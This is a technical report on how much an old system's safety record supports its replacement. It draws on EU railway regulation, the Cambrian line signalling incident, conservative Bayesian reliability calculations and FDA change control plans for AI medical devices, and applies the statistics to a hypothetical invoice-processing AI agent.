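The results depend on how realistic the simulated demands are, and a failure during the tests raises Littlewood and Wright's problem of how many failure-free runs to require after the repair. But statistical testing does give a numerical bound on the probability of common-cause failure, which the operator at Shearon Harris never had. Two channels running the same program cannot both fail more often than one of them does, so an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on one copy's chance of failure also applies to the chance that both fail together.

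## Changes to railway control systems in Europe

European railway law explicitly allows the use of evidence from predecessor systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out a common safety method for changes to the railway. Whoever proposes a change, often a train operator or the owner of the tracks, must decide whether it is significant and, if so, show that the risks are acceptable. One permitted way to do this is to compare the changed system with a similar one already in service.

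### Which changes are significant

A change with no impact on safety needs no further work under the regulation. For any other change, unless the member state has its own rule, the proposer decides by expert judgment whether it is significant, using six criteria:

- failure consequence, meaning the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it;
- novelty, both to the railway industry and to the organisation making the change;
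- complexity;
- monitoring, meaning whether the proposer would be unable to watch the change throughout the system's life and step in;
- reversibility, meaning whether the proposer would be unable to go back to the earlier system;
- additionality, meaning the combined effect of this change and recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

A significant change goes through a full risk management process, and an independent assessment body checks the process and its results. For other changes, the European Commission lets the proposer apply its own safety method and keep records that justify the decision. The regulation sets no weights or thresholds for the criteria, so two competent engineers could classify the same software update differently.

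Neither the FAA's definition of a major change nor the NRC's eight criteria include monitoring or reversibility. These two criteria are useful because a railway that can monitor a new version closely and quickly restore the old one can safely gather some of its evidence after installation. They help much less with a fault that stays hidden until it causes a collision. The additionality criterion covers the build-up of small changes, which JATR found aviation's process handled poorly.

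### Three ways to accept a risk

For each hazard in a significant change, the proposer can rely on a code of practice, a comparison with a similar system, or an explicit estimate of the risk. The proposer can combine these methods, and the assessment body is not allowed to dictate which to use.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when engineers apply it correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard, and it must be either widely recognised in the industry or justified to the assessor. If it meets these conditions, the proposer can treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis.

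The proposer must estimate the risk explicitly when codes and comparisons do not cover a hazard. The 2015 amendment set targets for technical systems. If a function's failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further after showing that the function fails at most once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows why no practical test could demonstrate the stricter figure for software. The amendment therefore also requires developers to control design faults through suitable safety and quality processes.

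### Using an existing system as the reference

The European Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", against which engineers can judge another system's risks. The reference system must still qualify for approval in the country where the proposer wants to make the change. It must also have functions and interfaces similar to those of the new system, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions.

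These conditions allow the old version of a system to serve as the reference for its replacement. The old version will often satisfy most of them easily, since the new version does the same job in the same place. The proposer can then accept the risks of every hazard that the reference covers, and can derive safety requirements from the old system's safety analyses or safety records. Hazard identification can be limited to checking that the reference is relevant and finding where the new system deviates from it. If the new system deviates, the proposer must either show that it is at least as safe as the reference, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate, or add safety measures if this cannot be shown.

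This is less strict than the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508, which Salako and colleagues describe as requiring an identical system. It is stricter than the FAA's changed product rule in one respect, because a reference system must be approvable today, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can sometimes keep a part on an older standard.

For software, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a deviation. A rewritten signalling program may have the same functions and interfaces as the old one, so a list of functional differences would be empty even if the rewrite had introduced a fault. The regulation also sets no minimum length of service or confidence level for "proven in use", so a short record can qualify as well as a long one.

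The regulation sets a stricter condition for reusing someone else's assessment. When a system has already gone through the process, another body assessing the same system may not reopen the first report. But the proposer must show that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same, not just similar, and that both assessments used equivalent criteria for accepting risk.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

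France has an older rule of the same kind, known as GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". A new or substantially modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system, or as existing systems that provide a comparable service. To meet the rule, engineers choose a suitable reference system, use accident data or safety analyses to establish how safe it is, and show that the new system poses no greater total risk to passengers, staff and other people.

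The word "globally" means that a lower risk from one hazard can offset a higher risk from another. Suppose an existing line has an expected 0.03 deaths a year from collisions and 0.02 at level crossings, and new signalling would change these to 0.01 and 0.03. The new signalling passes because the total falls from 0.05 to 0.04, although level crossings become more dangerous. Under the EU method, the proposer accepts risks hazard by hazard, so the increase at level crossings would probably need its own justification.

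GAME resembles the no-worse claim but specifies no confidence level, and serious accidents are usually too rare for accident counts alone to show whether a new system is as safe as the old one. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysis of each safety function. Small increases in risk can also accumulate across versions. If each version were 5% riskier than the one before, and nobody could detect a difference that small, the tenth replacement would be about 63% riskier than the original. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with the one before it would reduce this accumulation.

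### Modifying software under EN 50716

The detailed rules for software are in EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), from CENELEC, a European standards body for electrical technology. The standard replaces EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on trains. National bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

EN 50716 does not apply retrospectively. Existing software must meet the whole standard only if it undergoes a major modification, while a minor change must meet only the maintenance clause. The supplier must classify the change before starting work and submit its reasons to the validator, who is responsible for showing that the software meets its requirements. An independent assessor also evaluates the classification at all but the lowest of the standard's five integrity levels.

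For each change, the supplier does a change impact analysis of the overall system, including hardware, human interaction and the environment. The supplier then returns to the appropriate stage of development and repeats every later stage. Correcting a requirement would normally mean redoing the design, code and tests that depend on it, while correcting a coding error would mean returning only to the coding stage.

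Revalidating the software may involve only the changed components, all the affected components or the complete system. When there are several changes, the supplier must consider their cumulative effect, which CENELEC notes might require a complete re-test. The people who validate the change must be as independent as those who validated the original.

The standard is most explicit about evidence from earlier versions in its rules for development tools, such as the compilers that turn source code into a running program. The supplier must justify each new version of an important tool. It can rely on evidence from an earlier version if it shows that functional differences will not affect the tool's compatibility with the other tools, and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults. It can show this with a credible list of the changes and an analysis of how the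 tool's developer verified them. A supplier that cannot find out what changed therefore has little basis for carrying the evidence over.

CENELEC also requires suppliers to have a procedure for returning to the previous release, and to build in a way of identifying which version is running. Identifying the version makes it possible to attribute each success or failure to the correct one. Suppliers may use statistical evidence when validating pre-existing software, but at the two highest integrity levels they must also analyse how the software could fail and protect the system against those failures.

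Like aviation's rules, these rules fit retrained machine-learning models poorly. According to *Railway Applications* (2026), an entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, a draft amendment would add guidance on artificial intelligence without changing the technical requirements. The amendment's drafters consider standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical railway systems too immature to justify looser rules.

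### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

On 20 October 2017, a train in Wales approached a level crossing at 80 km/h despite a temporary limit of 30 km/h, which was meant to give people crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the incident partly to how the supplier had reused a design, in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

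The line had no conventional signals. A computer called the radio block centre sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. Signallers entered temporary restrictions through a separate system, GEST, which passed them to the block centre. The block centre lost these restrictions whenever it restarted, which happened 10 to 12 times a year, and GEST then had to reload them.

The restrictions needed the highest safety integrity level, 4, but the designers had built GEST only to level 2. To make up for this, the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on signallers to compare the GEST display with a printed list after each restart. This check worked only if the display was independent of the reloading, but one part of the GEST software handled both. That part stopped running, probably because of a corrupted database, so GEST did not reload the restrictions and the display kept showing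 the old ones as active. RAIB could not confirm the cause because, while staff were restoring the service, they deleted the database contents and the logs were overwritten.

Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software for the Madrid–Lerida high-speed line, for use on the Cambrian line and LGV Est, a French high-speed line. The safety case for the Cambrian version relied on the French one. It stated that the French product met its safety requirements and then analysed the differences between the two. But the French design was unfinished, which the safety report did not mention.

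Ansaldo later changed the French version to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory in the block centre. On LGV Est, track maintenance staff managed these restrictions from a separate location, and would otherwise have had to verify them for the signallers after every restart. The change also happened to remove the danger later exposed in Wales. Ansaldo could have changed the Cambrian system in the same way, even after it entered service, but thought the signallers' check was sufficient.

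The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an objection in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not required one. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's review of the whole French signalling system, and Lloyd's Register Rail closed the objection before that system had entered service. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. It also found that Network Rail, which owns the line, had not identified the gaps in the documents when it reviewed them.

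The Cambrian system entered full service in 2011, before the 2013 regulation, but the regulation's conditions for a reference system are a useful test of the argument. The French version was not yet in service, so it could not have been proven in use. Its operating conditions also differed, because different staff managed the restrictions. Even years of good service on the finished French line would have been weak evidence for the Welsh system, because the French block centre kept its restrictions when it restarted and so never depended on GEST to reload them.

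The Cambrian line's own record was not strong evidence either. At 10 restarts a year, it would have had about 66 between March 2011 and the incident. Even if GEST had reloaded the restrictions correctly every time, that record would have shown with 95% confidence only that it failed on at most about 1 restart in 22.

After the incident, staff at first entered all restrictions by hand after each restart and ran a test train before resuming normal service. RAIB recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory safety procedure for its role as client, including what to do when it relies on a system already accepted elsewhere. It also reminded independent assessors to check how thorough another body's review was before accepting its conclusions. That advice is in slight tension with the EU rule against reopening accepted assessments, but assessors can still check whether the new conditions of use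 match the original ones.

By June 2023, the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, had closed three of the five recommendations, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023). One of the two still open called for a technical solution that would restore the correct restrictions at integrity level 4 after a restart. Stewart (2024) reported in *RAIB Report*, a letter from the regulator, that both were now closed. The regulator can close a recommendation after seeing evidence of action or a justification for taking none, so closure alone does not show that the supplier installed the fix.

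## Calculating how far an old version's record supports its replacement

European railway engineers may accept a new system because it resembles one already in service, and French engineers may do so because it is "globally at least equivalent", but neither rule requires them to state how confident they are in the comparison. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) express that confidence as a number and calculate how much it supports relying on the new system. They consider cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its protection software with a program believed to be better, where both programs must meet the same requirements and handle the same demands.

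### Reasoning from a few beliefs

Their method starts from Bayesian inference. Before any tests, an assessor states a prior distribution, their estimate of how likely each possible failure probability is. Each clean run shifts some probability from high values to low ones, because an unreliable program is less likely to pass. Suppose the assessor thinks a program's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The program would pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. After ten clean runs, the chance that its failure probability is 1 in 10 has fallen from 50% to about 26%.

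To specify a full prior distribution, an assessor would need a probability for every failure rate between 0 and 1, and few people can defend such detail. An assessor can much more easily justify a statement like "I am at least 80% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands" than any particular distribution that fits it. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only statements of this kind. It considers every prior distribution that agrees with them, updates each one on the test results, and keeps the worst answer. The assessor doesn't have to believe in the distribution that produces this answer, which is only the worst case consistent with the assessor's claims.

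### What a no-worse claim is worth

Littlewood and colleagues write the no-worse claim as

P(new failure probability ≤ old failure probability) = c

so c = 0.9 means that the assessor is 90% confident the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. In their main example, the assessor is also 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.

The assessor sees a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one and a 1% chance that the old one fails on more than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the worst case these two possibilities never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the new system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The assessor has set no limit on the failure probability in the 11%, so the worst assumption is that the system always fails there. The expected failure probability is then 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about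 0.111.

Even a few tests improve this greatly, because a program that always fails can't pass one. After ten clean tests, the worst failure probability to assume for the doubtful cases is about 1 in 10, because a higher one would probably have produced a failure by now and a lower one would raise the expected failure probability less. The expected failure probability falls to 0.0051. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst value for the doubtful cases is about 1 in 500 and the expected failure probability is 0.00104.

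| Clean tests of the new system | Worst value in the doubtful cases (c = 0.9) | Worst-case expected failure probability (c = 0.9) | The same with c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a large difference before testing but almost none after 1,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is unsure of c can therefore compensate with a moderate amount of testing, at least when the target is near the old system's reliability.

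The same arithmetic applies to the invoice agent. Its 3,000 clean runs gave 95% confidence that its failure probability was at most 1 in 1,000. Such confidence is not strictly a degree of belief, but suppose the company treats it as one and is 90% sure that the new model is no worse. After 300 clean invoices on the new model, the worst-case expected failure probability is about 1 in 830. If the company is only 60% sure (c = 0.6), it is about 1 in 560. By the 3/n rule, those 300 invoices alone would support an upper bound of only 1 in 100.

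However, 1 in 830 is an average over the company's uncertainty, so the true failure rate could be higher. If the company wants to be 95% sure that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 invoices, the same beliefs support only 85% confidence, and no number of clean runs raises that. This is because, in the worst case, the remaining 15% of its belief is in failure rates just above 1 in 1,000, and a program with such a rate passes tests almost exactly as often as one that meets the target. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the general point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and particular observations. The company therefore has to decide which claim it needs before it does the calculation.

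### Why the result stops improving

In the table, the expected failure probability never falls below 0.001, even if c = 1 and however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system fails *at most* once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is *at most* as bad. The worst case consistent with both statements is always that both systems fail exactly once in 1,000 demands, and a system with that failure rate can pass any finite number of tests.

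A floor at the old system's level may be good enough for a replacement that only has to match it. For a stricter target, the assessor has to state a belief about how much better than 1 in 1,000 the old system might be. Littlewood and colleagues consider the belief that it has no faults. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance of this and c is 0.9, then there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are fault-free. Clean tests then make that case more probable, and the floor disappears. The worst-case expected failure probability is 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.000037 after 10,000. The floor stays if the chance that the old system is fault-free is no greater than the chance that the new one is worse, because the replacement could then be worse in every case where the old system is fault-free.

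This is plausible for protection software simple enough that engineers might have removed every fault, but not for an agent that runs on a language model. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, rule it out for driverless cars because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reason applies to the invoice agent.

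The assessor could also lower the floor by justifying a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure probability. In one example, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, but values well below that are quite likely. With c = 0.9, the floor falls to about 1 in 9,500, and there is only a 10% chance that the old system's failure probability is lower than that. With c = 0.99, the floor falls to about 1 in 100,000.

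Getting close to these floors takes a lot of testing. In a similar example with c = 0.9, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 clean tests to support a figure of 1.14 in 10,000. Supporting the same figure with 99% confidence takes only 40,394 if the old system is ignored. With c = 1 the comparison reverses, and matching the result of 100,000 clean tests without the old system's record would take about 175,000. The two approaches are not strictly comparable, since one gives an expected value and the other a confidence limit. Still, the comparison suggests that moderate confidence in a replacement may save no testing when the target is far below the failure probability the assessor can support for the old system.

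### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic starting point

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic once failure-free tests begin to arrive, although it looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

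An old version's record can make its replacement look too reliable, even when the replacement is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 demands or once in 10. The new one is identical if the old one was good, but fails once in 1,000 demands if the old one was bad. The new system then passes 100 tests. An assessor who applies the old system's distribution to the new one reasons that a program failing once in 10 demands would almost never pass 100 tests, so this must be the good one, and calculates an expected failure probability of about 1 in 9,700. But a program that fails once in 1,000 demands passes 100 tests 90% of the time, so the tests barely distinguish the two cases. The correct figure is about 1 in 1,900.

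The improvement turned a terrible program, which testing would have exposed, into a mediocre one that testing would probably miss. The gap between the shortcut and the worst case grows with more testing. In one of the paper's examples with c = 1, the shortcut gives about 1 in 112,000 after 100,000 clean tests, while the worst case is about 1 in 38,000.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way of scoring language models, suggests using an older version's results as the prior for ranking a newer one. In its simulations, this makes rankings from a small number of trials more accurate. But the simulations treat an update as a small random shift in the distribution each model's success rate comes from, so the old results are informative by construction. Using old results this way is reasonable for ranking, where a mistake puts a model in the wrong place on a list, but it would be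 much riskier as the basis for letting an agent make payments without approval.

### Where confidence in improvement comes from

These calculations depend on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated it in practice. The values in their examples are illustrative. For a bug fix, they suggest starting with c = 0.5, reasoning that programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. In their main example, this gives an expected failure probability of about 0.0013 after 1,000 clean tests, which is not much higher than with c = 0.9.

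Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for improvement, which support different claims:

- The developer built the new system with better methods. This is evidence about the products of those methods in general. The new system could still be an unusually poor product of a good process, or the old one an unusually good product of a worse process.
- The developer removed known faults. The new system is then probably better whatever the old one's failure probability was.
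- The developer added an independent safety monitor to the old system. The new system should then fail only on demands where the old one also failed, which supports very high confidence.
- Only the conditions of use changed, and the new ones are easier. This covers a program that earned its record in deliberately stressful tests, as well as one that moves to a less demanding site.

For the invoice agent, a check that blocks any payment above the order value is like the safety monitor, and a corrected sentence in the instructions is like the bug fix. Replacing the underlying model fits the first case, which is the weakest. The new model may be better on most tasks because its developer has improved its training, but that is little evidence that it is better at reading this company's invoices. Even the strong cases have exceptions. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can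 be more reliable than the old one by its own specification and still make the system less reliable, because the specification describes the system's needs incorrectly.

A long clean record also affects the first two kinds of evidence differently. If the new system is probably better no matter how good the old one was, more clean runs of the old system don't affect c. But if confidence rests on better methods in general, a long clean record suggests that the old system was unusually good and therefore harder to match. Salako and colleagues express this difference mathematically with two forms of the claim. One gives only the chance that the new system is no worse than the old one and that the old one is better than some level. The stricter form fixes the chance of improvement separately within ranges of the old system's reliability. It often allows a stronger conclusion, and Salako and colleagues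 call it unethical and dangerous to choose a form because it produces the most favorable result.

A company could also estimate c from its own history. Eight updates in a row that made the agent no worse would justify a c of about 0.9 under the rule for judging a developer's next product. But the company must first find out whether each update made the agent worse, which takes thousands of runs of each version if both fail about once in 1,000 invoices. A history of updates can therefore show how often obvious deterioration happens, but it provides much less evidence about small increases in rare failures.

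### When a longer clean record makes things harder

Salako and colleagues consider a driverless car tested in one city and moved to another. The same mathematics applies when the software changes instead of the city. The company wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in the second city, roughly the rate for American drivers. Before testing, it is 90% confident that the car meets a much stricter engineering goal, one per 10 billion miles, in each city. With no information about how the two cities compare, it needs 75.5 million miles without a death in the second city.

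Suppose the company is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. The formula in the paper then gives these requirements:

| Miles without a death in the first city | Miles without a death needed in the second |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

At best, the first city's record cuts the requirement by more than three-quarters. But beyond about 460 million miles, more safe driving there raises the requirement again, and eventually the company would be better off with no record from that city.

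The company's stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that the car is more dangerous in the second city, but don't specify how that chance depends on how safe the car is in the first. In the worst case, the car is more dangerous in the second city exactly when it is extremely safe in the first, and just dangerous enough there to miss the target. Every safe mile in the first city makes it more likely that the car is extremely safe there, and so makes this combination more likely.

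Few people would find that scenario believable, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it. They think such a result means the assessor has probably left out something the evidence supports, such as a reason to think that a car with an excellent record in one city will not be poor in another. That seems right, because ignoring part of the first city's record instead would hide the gap in the argument without filling it.

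The value of c can matter more here than in the protection-system example. A record from the old situation helps only when the argument connecting it to the new one is strong. If the company is only 80% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, less than its 90% confidence in the engineering goal, the formula requires at least 87 million miles in the second city, however many miles the company drives in the first.

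### Pooling many versions

A hierarchical model treats all of a developer's versions as draws from one population, whereas the no-worse claim links a system to a single predecessor. Each version has its own failure probability, and the spread of these probabilities, estimated from the records of earlier versions, becomes the prior for the next version. Littlewood and colleagues note that some engineers have advocated such models for safety-critical systems, including in the nuclear industry.

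This avoids having to claim that each version is better than the last, and it suits AI models, which developers release often. But the evidence it can provide is limited. Suppose that a developer's versions fail once in 1,000 runs on average, with a spread in failure rates equivalent to seeing one failure in 1,000 runs. A new version begins with only that much evidence, even if each earlier version ran a million times and its own reliability is not in doubt. Longer records of old versions make the spread more certain but not narrower. After n clean runs, the new version's expected failure probability is 1/(1,000 + n), so 1,000 clean runs halve it.

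Littlewood and colleagues see two drawbacks. The assessor needs a prior for the population as well as for the systems in it, and the population prior is even harder to justify than a prior for one system. The versions must also be similar enough to count as members of one population, which is hard to show for software. It may be harder still for AI models, since a developer can change the training data, model size and training method between releases.

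Some evidence suggests that pooling works for ordinary benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a newly released model's scores from a few of its own scores and a table of earlier models' results. Across 27 models, predictions were within 4.83 points of the true value with five scores for the new model, and within 2.57 points with ten. Adding those new scores helped more than adding old models to the table. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful for choosing between models, but not to distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in 100, because their scores differ by less than one point.

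A more direct method compares what two versions do with the same cases. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes trials that reuse data from one version when testing the next. Concordance between successive versions was 46–65% in three real case studies, so much of the evidence would still have to be new. The paper also warns that changes in the data over time could make the old results invalid for this purpose.

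### Runs that are not independent, and records with failures

The calculations above treat each run as an independent trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that assumption. Its model has two unknowns, the failure probability and the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every run has the same outcome as the first. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9998, so passing a million tests would be no more evidence of reliability than passing one.

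If the assessor gives even a small probability to positive dependence, confidence in a target at first rises as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes increasingly suggests a faulty test rather than a reliable program, because the tests may be too easy or failures may be going unnoticed. If the assessor also believes that the program may be fault-free, confidence does not collapse, but it can rise only so far. Under the formula in the paper on correlated tests, an assessor who is 70% sure that the program has no faults and gives a 5% chance to positive dependence can never become more than about 93% confident.

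Part of an agent's record may be misleading in this way if the company's invoices come from 30 templates, or if staff check them less carefully as the clean record grows. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model can't represent a program whose failure behavior changes when someone updates it. An assessor who is unsure both whether the runs are independent and how an update affects failures would have to combine two methods that each handle one of these problems.

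The no-worse calculations also assume that neither version has failed in the runs that count as evidence. That makes sense for reactor protection, where engineers take the system out of service and repair it after a failure. But most agents fail occasionally, and companies often update them because of those failures. Salako and colleagues leave records with failures to future work.

Littlewood and Wright showed that, after a program fails and is repaired, keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad reproduce their figures for a requirement of about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will all succeed. With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, a program with no failures needs 4,602 clean runs, and a program with one failure needs 9,229 runs in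 total. Restarting the count after the failure would require at most 9,204 runs in total, if the failure came on the last planned run, and far fewer if it came early.

Starting the record from zero after an update discards past failures as well as past successes. If the invoice agent had mispaid several suppliers before the update, the company should count those failures against the new version unless it has good evidence that the new model fixes them.

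### Applications to AI systems

Driverless cars are the main AI application of conservative Bayesian inference in this line of research. The studies use published accident rates and assumed confidence levels, so they show how the method behaves but don't certify any particular car.

For language models, researchers have mostly measured one version at a time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each response as an independent trial and estimates a failure probability by counting failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more elaborate statistical model that accounts for the operational profile, but it excludes agents because their tasks depend on one another through memory and tool use.

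*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does assess agents, and like the conservative methods it uses a set of priors. For each type of task, it combines test results with 32 different settings of the prior and reports the range of expected failure probabilities. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of tests. The priors also link an agent's results on different types of task. Extending them to link results from one version to the next would require evidence that the versions are similar, which Littlewood and colleagues found hard to obtain for conventional software.

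Part of the old version's record remains useful whatever the value of c. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after a model update, evaluators must recheck claims about what the system produces, but can often keep the task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. The invoice company can therefore run the new model on its 3,000 checked invoices, which already have the correct payments on file, for little more than the cost of computing. The results are a valid test of the new version only if nobody used those invoices to adjust it and they are still typical of new invoices.

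## Medical devices with changes approved in advance

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices in the United States can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how to test a new version before they build it. If the new version passes, they can release it without another review. The FDA calls this agreement a predetermined change control plan. The plan is an exception within a system that already relies heavily on comparisons with earlier devices.

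### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

The most common route to market is a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If a device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request a De Novo classification, after which the device can serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, based on evidence about the device itself.

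Substantial equivalence is looser than the European railway rule on reference systems, because a predicate does not have to be proven in use. A predicate may also have been cleared by comparison with an older predicate, so small losses can build up along the chain, as they can under France's GAME rule.

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change to the intended use of a device already on sale, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this rule to software. According to a summary of the 2016 draft by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, a new 510(k) was likely to be necessary if a change could create or alter a hazardous situation, called for a new safeguard, or affected how the device worked clinically. Security updates that affected nothing else usually did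 not need one. Neither did changes that only returned a device to its most recently cleared specifications, since the evidence behind the cleared version applies again.

Retraining a model could change its output for any patient, so a company that retrained every few months might need a new clearance each time.

### What a plan contains

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with an authorized plan, the manufacturer does not need the new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement that the change would otherwise require. In August 2025, the FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a 2024 edition with the same title and kept its three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA reviews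 each plan as part of an application to market the device.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These may include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.

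The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing updates, and fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. Test data must stay separate from training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer must still produce the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own quality records.

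The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance, manufacturers should assess the changes individually and in combination. The firm also mentions criteria for rolling back an update.

A device changed under a plan must keep its intended use. The FDA thinks it should generally also keep its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, because most changes to them would be difficult for the agency to assess in advance. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission. Plans can cover models that keep learning in service, which European aviation guidance still excludes, but the FDA suggests setting limits on what automatic updates may change.

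Under such a plan, the new version keeps the old version's permission to be on the market if it passes its own tests, but it does not inherit the old version's test results. This avoids some of the difficulty of deciding how much old evidence still counts, and makes the quality of the agreed tests much more important.

### Fibresolve's plan and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyzes lung CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from similar conditions without a biopsy. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route and cleared a version with a change control plan in November 2025.

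The clearance letter and public summary (FDA, 2025) list three kinds of permitted change. Imvaria can alter the model's architecture, train the model on new data, or add non-image inputs while keeping the original inputs. For each change, it must run software tests and show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the prior version, using the statistical standards of the original authorization. Performance must be at least "non-inferior", but the summary gives no numerical limit on how much worse a new version could be.

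The number appears in a study of the first update, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which compared versions 1 and 2 on the same 300 patients. Imvaria's chief executive is one of the study's authors. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the lungs can expel. If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1.

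The protocol required the update to meet the same statistical endpoints as the original device. The study lists thresholds of 30% for sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the device flags, and 80% for specificity, the share of other patients it does not flag. The protocol also required the statistical comparison with version 1 to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more in either measure.

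| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, which is reasonable evidence that it is not much worse than version 1. The study does not establish that version 2 is better, since both intervals include zero. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison efficient, because the versions agreed on 96.7% of cases and only the other cases could show a difference between them. Part of that agreement was automatic, since version 2 used the old model for the 29 patients who had no lung measurement.

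However, the test cases did not match the device's operational profile. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* limits the device to scans with slices no more than 3 mm thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. Of the 40 patients in this group who had IPF, version 2 flagged 23 and version 1 flagged 22. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report the test against the 10-point margin for all 300 patients but not separately for the 137.

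The same 300 patients had supported the original authorization. Imvaria did not train either version on them, but repeated use still weakens a test set. If a company tries several candidate updates on the same patients and releases one that passes, that update may have passed partly by luck. The study acknowledges that it is not an independent external validation because it reused these patients.

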